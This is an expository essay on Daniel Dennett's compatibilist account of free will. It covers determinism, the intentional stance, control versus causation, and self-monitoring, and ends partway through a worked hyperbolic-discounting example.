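# Daniel Dennett on free will, and whether a machine that can change itself could be free

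## Determinism, the main positions on free will, and Dennett's claim

Free will is the kind of control over one's choices and actions that makes them up to oneself. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity. Blame and praise seem fair only when people's acts are up to them, but it is hard to see how any act could be up to anyone if every event follows from earlier events by laws of nature. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher of mind at Tufts University, thought people had greatly overrated this difficulty. He held that free will is a capacity for self-control that people acquire as they grow up, that it comes in degrees, and that a creature made entirely of mechanisms can have it. This leaves open whether a machine could have it too.

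### Determinism

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett defines determinism as the thesis that "there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future". A future is physically possible if it is consistent with both the present state of the world and the laws of nature. Steward (2006) points out in *Determinism and Inevitability* that Dennett borrowed this definition from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, an opponent of his.

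*The Powers of Rational Beings*, a textbook chapter by van Inwagen (2009), illustrates determinism with Jane, who is trying to decide whether to tell all or go on with a life of deception. It seems to her that two roads lead away from the present, but if determinism is true, only one does. The other starts just beyond a small gap, and crossing it would take a miracle, meaning a violation of a law of nature. In a drawing of the roads, the gap is small enough that they still look like a fork from across the room. Van Inwagen also supposes that God put the universe back exactly as it was at noon on 11 March 1893 and let it run again. Under determinism, however many times God did this, the same two world wars and Kennedy's assassination would follow, and Jane would reach the same decision.

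Under determinism, a person's deliberation has sufficient causes of its own, but it is still one of the causes of what she does. If she had decided differently, she would have acted differently. People often confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. The eighteenth-century philosopher Holbach compared a man to a swimmer whom the current carries along while he believes himself free. Philosophers on both sides of the free-will debate reject the comparison, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*.

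Determinism concerns what follows from a complete description of the world and a complete statement of its laws, not what anyone can predict. No finite being has either the description or the laws. Some deterministic systems are chaotic and very hard to forecast, and some systems that involve chance are easy to forecast in certain respects. For example, a friend who knows Jane well might guess her decision correctly even if determinism is false.

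Determinism is also confused with the thesis that everything that happens has a cause, which is weaker because a cause may make its effect likely without making it certain. Dennett himself was not always careful about the difference, and Dennett (2017), *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, defines determinism as the weaker thesis. This does little harm to his own argument, because he thinks free will is safe either way, but the strongest objections to him rely on the strict definition. Whether strict determinism is true remains open. Some people think quantum mechanics has refuted it, and others dispute that.

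### The positions

Suppose that Jane does tell all. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, she did not do so of her own free will, and neither did anyone else ever do anything freely. Some of them are libertarians, who believe that people do have free will and conclude that determinism is false: while Jane hesitated, both roads really were open. (The political view of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

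Free-will sceptics deny that anyone has the kind of free will Jane would need to deserve praise for her honesty. Many have been hard determinists, who argue that we lack it because determinism is true. Others think creatures like us could not have it whether or not determinism is true.

Compatibilists hold that Jane could have acted freely even if determinism is true, though they need not believe that it is. For them, her freedom depends on how she came to her decision. The Stoic Chrysippus argued in the third century BC that your actions are up to you when they come about through your own choices and your own view of the options. Hobbes, Hume and Mill were also compatibilists, while Kant called the position a "wretched subterfuge".

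Compatibilism is now the majority view among philosophers. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed philosophers in the autumn of 2020. According to its results page, *Free will*, 59.2 per cent of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent towards libertarianism and 11.2 per cent towards there being no free will. About 4.6 per cent were undecided and 2.5 per cent found the question too unclear to answer. Among departments comparable with those in the 2009 survey, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, while support for libertarianism and for the denial of free will fell slightly.

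Only 23 per cent of the invited philosophers completed the survey, so the figures are rough. Dennett liked to cite the 2009 results against scientists who deny free will, and wrote that almost nine out of ten philosophers rejected their position. That overstates the result, because he counts undecided philosophers as rejecting it; about 73 per cent favoured one of the two rival views. "Compatibilism" also covers many accounts of what freedom is, so majority support for it does not show that most philosophers accept Dennett's version.

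### Alternatives and sources

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the phrase "up to her" implies that Jane could have done something else and that she was the source of what she did. Specialists call these two ideas "leeway" and "sourcehood". In a passage quoted in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, the libertarian Robert Kane combines them, as most people do. He writes that we feel we could have chosen otherwise, and that this suggests ultimate control lies "in us and not outside us".

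A person can have an alternative without being the source of the action, or be its source without having an alternative. Van Inwagen describes a man, John, who is wondering whether to leave a room and does not know that the door is locked. If John decides to stay, he had no alternative, yet his staying seems to be his own doing. Conversely, if Jane's choice depended on a random event in her brain, she would have had an alternative, but one may doubt whether the outcome came from her.

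Determinism seems to threaten both alternatives and sourcehood. It threatens alternatives because, as van Inwagen argues, our acts would then be consequences of the remote past and the laws of nature, neither of which is up to us. It threatens sourcehood because the causes of Jane's decision run back through her character and upbringing to a time before she was born. An incompatibilist who presses this second worry can grant that Jane deliberated and that her deliberation made a difference, but still object that she would be responsible only in the way a chess-playing computer is responsible for its moves. Dennett kept both ideas but argued that each requires much less than incompatibilists suppose.

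### The intentional stance

Dennett had long thought about chess-playing computers, and he did not consider it insulting to compare people to them. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing against such a computer might predict its next move.

Someone taking the *physical stance* uses the laws of nature to work out how the machine's circuits will change from one state to the next. This would work in principle but would take far too much work, so in practice people use it only for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the machine works as its makers intended and follows its program. Dennett thought that the best chess programs were already too complex in 1971 for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the *intentional stance*, which means ascribing to the machine certain information (the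 positions of the pieces, perhaps the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops) and goals (checkmate, winning pieces), then working out the most rational move.

An *intentional system* is anything whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett declined to ask whether the computer *really* has beliefs. He wrote that the prediction is the same whether one calls the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". The choice of stance is practical, so the same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent and the physical stance as its repairman without contradiction. Predictions from the intentional stance assume that the machine is well designed, so a flaw in the program can make them wrong.

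The intentional stance applies very widely, even to a thermostat, but it is useful only where behaviour is complicated enough. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett describes a thermostat set to 65 degrees as noticing that the room had become colder than that, wanting it back at 65, and closing a switch because it believed this would warm the room. Talk of wanting adds nothing here, because one simple mechanism accounts for every closing of the switch. An animal, however, may look for food in many ways in response to many sensory cues. Bennett finds it incredible that physiology alone would show what those movements have in common, whereas the description "it is looking for food" makes this clear at once.

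In the 1971 paper, Dennett makes a remark that is important for free will, though almost in passing. He says that we successfully treat computers as intentional systems whatever their substance or origin, and regardless of "the determinacy or indeterminacy of their operations". If he is right, a complete physical explanation of Jane's decision would not displace the explanation that she valued honesty more than comfort. Both could be true, just as a chess program can be correctly described by its wiring and by its strategy. But nobody blames a chess program for a cruel sacrifice. Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial", and he set aside the question of its place in "the community of moral agents". The intentional stance makes room for reasons in a mechanical world, but freedom requires a good deal more.

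### Control

In an interview with April Cashin-Garbutt, published as *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2019), Dennett said that free will has to do with control and "has nothing to do with physics, determinism, or indeterminism". He defined it as "the moral competence of an autonomous agent". Someone with this competence can take advice, plan ahead, imagine consequences and respond to reasons. He said small children and animals lack it because nobody can explain to them why they should not do something. He also compared free will to money, which is real even though it depends on a settled pattern of human agreement.

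For a 2018 lecture, Dennett proposed to set the term "free will" aside as hopelessly entangled in controversy and to speak instead of autonomy, "a particularly potent variety of self-control" (CMU Humanists, *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett*, 2018). In the abstract of *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) returns to the term "free will", defines it in nearly the same way, as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and says it is independent of both determinism and indeterminism.

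The 2017 paper contains a thought experiment supporting the part of that declaration about indeterminism. To save the world from a space pirate, you must answer three questions using a gadget with YES and NO buttons and YES and NO pedals. After each question, a sign lights up telling you whether to use the buttons or the pedals, and a random quantum event determines which. You answer correctly and save the world. Nobody could have predicted your movements, however well informed about the physics, but you plainly deserve the credit.

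Dennett used the case against the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris, who had claimed that we can take no credit for what happens to the extent that chance is involved. The case succeeds against a claim that sweeping. It is weaker against a libertarian, who cares whether the answer itself was open, because chance here affects only which limb gives the answer. The case does not bear on determinism, so Dennett needs a separate account of what control is and why a determined agent can have it.

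Dennett's guiding phrase was "the varieties of free will worth wanting", the subtitle of *Elbow Room*. People have used the words "free will" for several different powers, including the power to choose without any cause and the power to be absolutely unpredictable. Dennett first asks what we would lose by lacking each power, rather than which one the words really mean. If we would lose nothing we have reason to care about, we need not regret lacking it. A critic may object that the power people wanted was the very one he dismissed.

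Dennett worked on the subject for about fifty years. "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973) discusses the moral side of the stances, and Gary Watson reprinted it in his anthology *Free Will* (1982). *Elbow Room* (1984), which grew out of Dennett's 1983 John Locke Lectures, is the first full statement of the position. *Freedom Evolves* (2003) adds an account of how natural selection and culture could have produced creatures with such control. In January 2014 he published a long review of Harris's short book *Free Will*, and the 2017 paper is the journal version of that review. Harris replied within weeks in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014). Much of their quarrel concerned whether the freedom Dennett defends is the one ordinary people believe they have. *Just Deserts* (2021) is a book-length debate with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, a free-will sceptic, on whether anyone ever deserves blame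 or punishment.

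## The difference between being caused and being controlled

Dennett linked free will to control, a word he used much as engineers do. A control system has something that can vary, a goal for it, a sensor that measures how far it is from the goal, and a way to push it back. The controller receives information about the result of each push, which affects the next one. Engineers call this feedback. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a room. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett wrote that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. He allowed something merely like a desire to count as wanting, so a thermostat qualifies.

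Causing something takes much less than controlling it. In the abstract of his 2019 lecture, Dennett uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to distinguish the two. A person who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight, and she controls where the barrel points. Once the bullet leaves the barrel, she can't correct for a gust of wind or a target that steps aside. Nobody controls the bullet then, although the explosion, gravity and the air cause its whole path. A guided missile obeys the same laws of physics, but it has sensors that detect the target and fins that correct its course, so when the target turns, the missile turns too. Both the bullet and the missile could exist in a deterministic universe.

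If an operator on the ground watches pictures from a missile and steers it by radio, she controls it remotely. If the guidance system is on board, the missile steers itself. Dennett calls this control from within "autonomy". A bullet in flight has no operator, but it has no autonomy either, so showing that nobody else controls a thing does not show that it controls itself.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses the philosopher Adina Roskies's idea of a control variable to explain why we might say that Jane's reasons control her decision, even though her neurons cause it. A control variable is a parameter whose changes lead to systematic changes in some outcome. On this account, mental states are control variables for what people do, while exact neural states are too fine-grained. If Jane valued honesty less, her decision would change in an orderly way, whereas exchanging one precise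 pattern of firing for a very similar one would usually make no difference that matters. This seems right about single neurons but too strong for physiology in general, since low blood sugar makes people bad-tempered quite systematically. Something can also be a control variable without being a controller, since wind speed systematically affects where a bullet lands even though the wind does not steer it.

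### Degrees of freedom

A degree of freedom is an independent way in which a system can vary. A door on its hinge has one, and a human arm has seven. Each degree of freedom is useful only if something controls it, since otherwise outside forces will set it. For example, if a ship's rudder is loose, the sea determines which way the ship turns.

The abstract in *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2018) describes autonomy as self-control and as a basic feature of life. Bacteria, oak trees and ants have a simple form of it. They must be sensitive to the opportunities for action around them, but they don't need anything like consciousness. Evolution has given animals many detectors of such opportunities, and each detector is useful because it helps the animal control some degree of freedom.

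People have far more degrees of freedom than other animals. A child who learns to talk can make promises, tell lies and keep secrets, and must learn to manage these abilities. In a passage from his memoir that CAS-Group (2025) quotes, Dennett calls free will "an achievement" of people who have learned to control their many degrees of freedom. According to the abstract from CMU Humanists, society demands that we exercise this control, and human consciousness is a product of that demand.

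In the interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Dennett described a military drone that a human operates remotely. Engineers have to move the operator's powers of control into the drone, one at a time. Dennett asked what they would have to put on board before they could cut "the puppet strings" and leave the drone autonomous. He used the case to take apart the homunculus, the imaginary little person in the brain who watches what comes in and makes the decisions.

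Holding a drone at a steady height is easy, and autopilots already do it. The operator also recognises what the camera shows, remembers what the mission is for, and notices when circumstances have changed. She may doubt her first impression, or weigh the mission against the risk to a bystander. If the engineers cut her link to the drone after installing only the autopilot, it would fly on steadily with nobody controlling where it went. As they install more of these abilities, the drone takes over more of her work, and they never need to interrupt the ordinary causation in its circuits. An incompatibilist can accept all this and still doubt that the finished drone would be free.

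Dennett did not think self-steering was enough for full autonomy either. He said in the same interview that a self-driving car of the kind now in development would be "very much a slave", and contrasted it with an imaginary car that could decide it did not want to drive people around. A machine can be very good at pursuing goals that somebody else chose for it, but to change those goals it must also be able to modify itself.

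### Is determinism a puppeteer?

The cover of Harris's *Free Will* shows the strings of a marionette. Harris writes that compatibilism amounts to the creed that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. In his reply, Dennett objects that the causes of our choices are mostly nothing like a puppeteer. When sunlight bounces off a ripe apple and causes him to pick it, he is not under the control of "Captain Worldaroundme". He is controlling himself, with information that he gets from the world. The argument has four steps:

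1. To be unfree in the way a puppet is unfree is to be under the control of something else.
2. Controlling something takes an agent with information about it and goals for it.
3. The past and the laws of nature have no information about us and no goals for us.
4. So even if the past and the laws fix everything we do, they do not control us, and we are not their puppets.

The second premise fits the examples. When a puppet's arm goes the wrong way, the puppeteer sees it and pulls a string. The state of the universe a billion years ago cannot detect Jane's hesitation and correct for it. However, a marksman who knew exactly how the wind would blow could hit his target without feedback. A designer with complete foresight might control people in the same way, and agents whom others have designed or manipulated are a harder case for Dennett. Still, the third premise is true unless somebody set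 up the past with our actions in mind.

The argument answers Harris's comparison with a puppet well, but it is much weaker against an incompatibilist who never mentions control by another agent. People can be unfree without any controller. A man in a locked room cannot leave even if the wind slammed the door, and Dennett himself thinks some people lack free will because of serious deficiencies in self-control. Harris also raises the problem without a puppeteer when he asks where the freedom is in being satisfied with thoughts and actions that come from prior events "that you had absolutely no hand in creating".

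Dennett answers that the description is false. Infants have had no hand in the events that shape them, but an adult's earlier choices help cause her later ones. If Jane resolved years ago to stop lying to her friends, that resolution helps explain why she is now inclined to tell all. Dennett compares this to learning to speak or read, which we also do with a lot of help. This is a fair reply to the words "absolutely no hand", but it does not remove the worry, because Jane's resolution had causes too, and they lead back to a time when she had no hand in anything. Dennett accepts this but denies that it matters.

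Robert Kane, the libertarian who wrote of ultimate control lying "in us", thinks it matters a great deal where our actions originate. Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, accepts that many kinds of freedom are compatible with determinism, but insists on one that is not, the power to be "the ultimate creator and sustainer" of one's own purposes. Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane's Libertarianism* sets out the related idea of ultimate responsibility, which requires the sources of our actions to lie in us rather than in something beyond our control, such as decrees of fate, acts of God, or past causes together with the laws of nature. God would be a controller and the laws of nature are not, but both are on the list because Kane is concerned with where the source lies. Dennett has shown that determinism does not put us under anyone's control, but his puppet argument does not address whether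 we need to be the original sources of our purposes.

### Chance inside the agent

Harris argues that our wills either have prior causes or are products of chance, and that we are not responsible either way. The philosopher Lemos, whose libertarianism is close to Kane's, says that he and Dennett both think this is a bad argument, though for different reasons.

In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Dennett looked for a place in human decision-making where chance could support the libertarian view of free will. He started from the philosopher David Wiggins's point that an act without sufficient causes might still make sense in the light of the agent's reasons. This point answers critics of libertarianism who say that an event is either determined or random, and that nobody is responsible for random acts. The word "random" suggests that an act is pointless, but an undetermined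 act need not be.

The buttons-and-pedals case comes from this essay. In the original, which has no space pirate, a subject answers ten easy questions for a reward, and a radium device determines by chance whether she must use her hands or her feet. Even a physicist who knew everything about her could predict her movements only conditionally, for example, that if the sign calls for pedals, her foot will go down on NO. Someone who knows only that she is sensible and wants the money can predict all ten answers outright. Dennett admitted that this was "a cheap trick", since the physicist could work out the answers too. Still, the case shows that an action can be intelligible, and the agent's own, when chance has affected how she carries it out.

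Because the radium device is outside the agent, Dennett next imagined chance operating inside the agent. A shopper wants a can of tomato soup and faces several hundred identical cans. A random event in his brain might settle which one he reaches for. Dennett thought chance might well play this part in many small details of what we do, but he saw that this would not satisfy a libertarian, because there is little point in being free to choose a particular can if one is not free to choose between buying it and stealing it.

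He then proposed what philosophers now call a two-stage model. When someone faces an important decision, a "consideration-generator" in her produces relevant thoughts, partly by chance. She rejects some, weighs the rest, and acts on the result. Jones, for example, must choose between jobs in Chicago and at Swarthmore. Considerations A to F occur to her, and because of them she accepts the Swarthmore job. Just after she has telephoned, she thinks of G, which would have made her choose Chicago. If it was a matter of chance whether she thought of G in time, nobody could have predicted her decision, however much they knew about her beliefs and desires. Yet she would have had sensible reasons for either choice.

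Dennett gave six reasons for recommending the model. One was that it puts chance in the only plausible place, since it would be insane to want a coin flip after deliberation had already found the best course. Another was that people are usually short of time, so trying out a partly random sample of considerations may be an efficient way to decide. The model also lets moral education affect which considerations are likely to come up without fixing the outcome.

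Dennett thought the most important reason for his two-stage model was that it helps explain how our decisions can be our own. If heredity and upbringing settled a decision like weights on a scale, the agent would only be the place where they met. In the two-stage model, she selects from the considerations that come to mind, as someone does in finding a geometry proof, and we take more pride in a proof than in correct long division. She also decides when to stop thinking and act, knowing that she could have gone on.

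Dennett then pointed out that his model does not need indeterminism. Computers produce "random" numbers by a deterministic process, and the numbers are useful because no one can detect a pattern in them. The thoughts that occur to Jones might likewise depend on something irrelevant, such as what she had for breakfast, and the model would work just as well. Bob Doyle, who defends a two-stage model with real quantum chance, objects in *Daniel Dennett's Compatibilism*, on his website Information Philosopher, that random-number programs are artificial and need an author. That objection does not apply to influences like breakfast, which no one has to program. Doyle's better point is that only real indeterminism breaks the chain of causes that runs back to before Jones was born. Dennett did not deny this, and he conceded at the end of the essay that he had done little to relieve the worry Wiggins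 called the "cosmic unfairness" of determinism.

### Kane's objection

According to Information Philosopher's *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?*, Kane said in correspondence that he had thought of a two-stage model independently but left it unpublished because he wanted "something more". In such a model, the agent doesn't control which thoughts occur to her by chance. Her character and values then determine what she chooses, so by the time she exercises control, only one outcome is possible.

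Kane therefore wants some decisions to be undetermined at the moment of choice. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to a meeting witnesses an assault and must choose whether to help the victim or go on to work. She has strong reasons for both and makes an effort to do each. Noise in her brain leaves it open which effort will succeed, but whichever does, she acts for her own reasons. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions because people make their own characters through them.

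This exposes him to a well-known problem about luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains. In another possible world exactly like the businesswoman's up to the moment of decision, she decides the other way. Nothing about her before that moment accounts for the difference, so it looks like luck. Two-stage models avoid this problem but have another. Incompatibilists usually hold that a decision is not up to someone if it follows from things that were not up to her. Jones's choice of Swarthmore follows from her character and the thoughts that happened to occur to her. A libertarian who calls it free seems to have given up the usual reason for thinking that determinism rules out freedom, which compatibilists such as Dennett never accepted.

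In a 2024 book, Kane allows that thoughts that come to mind by chance may incline an agent towards a choice, but holds that they must not settle it. Carter, in *Deliberating Deliberative Libertarian Views*, replies with the case of a man who is late for a job interview and sees an elderly woman who needs help crossing the street. A memory of his grandmother comes to him by chance, he judges that he ought to help, and perhaps two seconds later he decides to. Carter asks what could happen in those two seconds that would make the man free, apart from the indeterminism itself. It is hard to see what Kane can offer, since an extra chance of doing something else would not give the man more control over whether he helps.

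*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) argues from a biological perspective that the universe is not deterministic, so real alternatives "come for free" and the pressing question is where control comes from. Dennett would agree that this is the pressing question. But the paper also claims that low-level indeterminacy is what makes control possible, because an organism in an open world has to make happen what it wants to happen. The example of the guided missile suggests otherwise. The missile needs its sensors and fins because the target may move, and it would need them just as much if the target's movements were determined.

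### Being unpredictable to rivals

Unlike the past and the laws of nature, other people sometimes try to control us. Dennett draws here on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, only has to consider probabilities. Once a second person arrives, he also has to consider what she intends and how much she knows about his plans.

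Dennett's Erasmus Prize essay, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will* (2025), describes an arms race between persuaders and their intended victims. As part of the defence, parents pass on folk tales about people who fall for smooth talkers. Dennett thought neuroscientists made a harmful mistake by announcing that resistance is useless because we are already puppets. In the 2019 abstract, he even accepts Harris's line about the puppet who loves his strings. He says that loving them involves protecting them from anyone who would use them, which requires keeping your thinking private.

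Rock-paper-scissors shows how much privacy a person needs to avoid being controlled. A player whose choices follow a pattern will lose to an opponent who spots it, so the best policy is to have no pattern, for instance by following a secret, random list of moves. The list can come from a deterministic process, as long as the opponent cannot discover it. In *How Life is Like a Game of Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Dennett says that only someone playing against God would need quantum indeterminacy, because God could read any list. He thinks people noticed the real value of being hard to predict and inflated it into a wish to be unpredictable in principle.

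How much unpredictability is enough depends on the opponent. Doyle reports that Dennett conceded that quantum randomness is better than a computer's imitation of randomness for encrypting messages, because an eavesdropper might work out the procedure behind the code and read them. Similarly, someone who learned enough about a person's brain could predict her choices. But indeterminism would protect her poorly, because a rival could still take advantage of knowing that she would give in nine times out of ten.

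## How a mechanism can monitor and change itself

Dennett had to explain how a mechanism could assess and change its own ways of choosing, including the goals that others gave it. He answered with a series of abilities, each simple enough for natural selection or an engineer to add to the ones before it.

### Fixed routines and the Sphex wasp

A heating system on a timer comes on at six every morning, even in a heatwave. It has one response to one trigger, and the result makes no difference to what it does next. In his reply to Harris, Dennett imagines a robotic doll that plays bridge this way, always putting down its highest card in the suit.

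For about thirty years, Dennett's example from nature was *Sphex*, a digger wasp whose story he took from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. One experimenter did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett used it to describe a common fear about free will, that we are sphexish too and our routines are merely harder to expose.

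The story is misleading about wasps. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Some of Fabre's wasps kept inspecting the burrow until he gave up, but wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket in after he had moved it two or three times. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham found a wasp that stopped inspecting on the fifth trial. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book from which he probably took the story reports it in the same paragraph.

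In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most careful test, in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. The extra visit to the burrow may even be useful, since some species turn round inside it to pull the prey in after them.

A wasp that breaks the loop has not necessarily noticed it, because a simple counter that dropped the inspection after five tries would have the same effect. But *Sphex* is a poor example of a fixed routine, and Dennett was too quick to treat it as typical of insects. His argument about free will still holds, because it needs only the idea of an agent that cannot notice it is repeating itself, and the bridge-playing doll fits that idea better than the wasp.

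### Feedback, learning and looking ahead

A thermostat has feedback, so it can regulate a room's temperature during a heatwave, but it doesn't correct its own errors. If someone installs it above a radiator, it will misread the temperature of the house for as long as it stays there.

Learning changes the mechanism's own dispositions. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, distinguished four kinds of creature by how they find good actions:

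- *Darwinian creatures* have a design fixed at birth, and natural selection removes the bad designs by killing their owners.
- *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out various actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
- *Popperian creatures* try out actions in the head first. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".
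- *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have designed, above all words.

The weakness of Skinnerian learning is that an early mistake may be fatal. A Popperian creature avoids some of these mistakes because its inner model contains a lot of information about its surroundings. Dennett remarks that the model cannot be a miniature copy of the world, because then a hot stove in your head would burn the finger you put on it. The model only has to favour, more often than not, the actions that would work in the real world.

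Dennett used a related distinction in *Freedom Evolves*, taken from Gary Drescher, a theorist of artificial intelligence. He explained it in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason. A *situation-action machine* has a list of rules of the form "in situation X, do A" and no information about why the rules are good. A *choice machine* works out the probable outcome of each of several actions and picks the one whose outcome it values most. The chess computer Deep Blue was a choice machine. Dennett said that both are machines, but the choice machine is much freer.

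How evolution got from one kind of creature to the next is less clear. In a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2019) agreed that he had "skimped" on it and offered only a sketch. This is a gap in his history of the mind, but his argument about free will requires only that a mechanism can have each of these abilities.

### Judging one's own judgements

A creature with a very good model of the world may still have no model of its own faults. Suppose Jane told a friend a lie because she judged it harmless, and the friend found out and was hurt. Simple learning might make Jane uneasy around this friend. If she also remembers how she judged the lie beforehand, and that she had wrongly judged two earlier lies harmless, she can learn that her sense of what is harmless is unreliable when the truth would embarrass her. She can then adopt a policy, such as waiting a day before she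 decides to keep something embarrassing to herself.

To do this, Jane needs a record of her past judgements. Many steps usually lead to an outcome, and it is hard to tell which one was the mistake. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the problem of credit assignment. Dennett thought that people can often solve it because they have language. He compared language to high-speed photography, which first let scientists study very fast events at their leisure. Once Jane puts a judgement into words, she can return to it later, compare it with others and go through them in any order.

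Language also lets other people help. Chimpanzees may be good at reading each other's behaviour, Dennett says, but they never compare notes or ask one another for the reasons behind a conclusion. Jane may never have noticed that she always says "it was harmless", but her friend can tell her.

### Self-monitoring and self-modification

An agent monitors itself when it tracks its own states, choices and mistakes. It modifies itself when it uses that information to change its own dispositions or rules of choice. If Jane kept an accurate diary of her lies for twenty years and went on lying, she would be monitoring herself without modifying herself.

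Ordinary learning can change an agent without any self-monitoring. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever comes to press it more often, but it need not have any information about its habit. Other people can also change an agent without relying on its self-monitoring. If a hypnotist secretly removed Jane's urge to lie, she might become more honest, but not because of anything she had noticed about herself.

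Many real changes come partly from the agent and partly from others. Suppose Jane sees from her record that she is often evasive, and asks a friend to challenge her whenever she is. The friend contributes much to the change, but Jane would not have asked if she had found no fault in her record. A reasonable test of whether a change counts as self-modification is whether it depends in this way on the agent's own assessment of itself.

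Harris writes that we do not exactly change ourselves, because we have only ourselves to do the changing with, although he accepts that people influence one another. Dennett asks why, in that case, we cannot get others to help us change, or remind, admonish and reason with ourselves as we do with them. He adds that we hold people responsible for encouraging a friend's violent tendencies, and that the same reasoning applies to someone who encourages her own. Harris's remark does not rule out self-modification, because a person has many dispositions and can use some of them to change others.

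### Higher-order intentional systems

People can predict an intentional system, such as a chess computer, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In his 1976 paper *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett defined a *second-order* intentional system as one to which we ascribe beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, whether someone else's ("she hopes that he wants to stay") or its own ("she wishes that she did not want to smoke"). Adding further layers gives third-order systems and so on, and the term *higher-order* covers them all.

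It is easy to ascribe too much to an animal that seems to manipulate another's beliefs. Dennett discusses a dog whose master was sitting in the only chair she was allowed to sleep in. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out, but she may only have learned that scratching brings him to the door. By contrast, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing does lure predators away from its nest by giving them a false belief. Dennett counts the bird as a second-order system even though the trick is instinctive and the bird need not think about deceiving them.

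Higher-order beliefs and desires are not enough for free will. Those about the agent itself matter more, provided that the agent can act on them. Dennett follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons differ from other animals in having desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt called a creature without such desires a "wanton". It may have strong and conflicting desires, but it does not care which of them moves it to act.

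Dennett argues that people act on a desire to have different desires by treating themselves as they would treat another person, with arguments, threats or bribes. This takes self-knowledge, since they must ask themselves what their motives are before they can hope to change them.

This is also why giving reasons matters. Dennett draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who connected acting intentionally with being able to answer the question "Why are you doing that?" Someone who can take part in this exchange can be argued into or out of an action, and Dennett says that a person who cannot listen to reason about some matter is not responsible for what she does in it. The abstract of *The Self as a Responding—and Responsible—Artifact* (2003) explains our impression of having a unified self as a product of evolution in communicating agents, who have to answer questions about their own decisions.

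### How one choice can settle a later one

Harris says that he did not consciously choose coffee over tea one morning, because events in his brain that he could neither inspect nor influence made the choice for him. Dennett answers that Harris has left out time, since a choice now can alter settings in the brain that will determine a later choice. The person cannot inspect those settings, and by the time they take effect it is too late to change them, but she influenced the later choice when she made the earlier one.

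A tennis player has no time to deliberate once the serve is on its way. Unconscious processes determine whether she returns it with a lob or a hard backhand. But she chose to practise, and months of practice have shaped those processes, so she controls her strokes indirectly.

Harris agrees that you can clear your house of sweets in the morning so that you are unlikely to eat dessert in the evening. But he says you cannot know why you were able to do this today and not yesterday. Dennett replies that you often can know, because you may remember exactly which train of thought persuaded you.

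Dennett's reply is right about many cases, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if you have no idea why you cleared out the sweets today, you still influenced what you ate this evening. Harris could instead object that the person who cleared the house was herself the product of causes that others set going. A later section discusses this objection.

### A worked example

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett drew on the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who studies why people act against preferences they held earlier. Ainslie's *'Free Will' as Recursive Self-Prediction* starts from the fact that people and animals value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. Economists usually assume that the value falls by a fixed percentage for each day of waiting. An agent that valued rewards this way would never change its mind between two of them simply because time passed, since each day would raise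 the value of both in the same proportion.

Many experiments point instead to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value is inversely proportional to the delay:

value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

Here *k* is the agent's impatience. Ainslie compares the effect to walking towards a low building with a taller one some way behind it. From far off the tall one looks taller, but up close the low one does.

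Suppose that an agent with *k* = 1 per day can have either 50 points on day 10 or 100 points on day 15. Its valuations change as follows:

| Day | Value of the 50 points | Value of the 100 points | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/11 = 4.55 | 100/16 = 6.25 | 100 |
| 3 | 50/8 = 6.25 | 100/13 = 7.69 | 100 |
| 6 | 50/5 = 10 | 100/10 = 10 | none |
| 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/7 = 14.29 | 50 |

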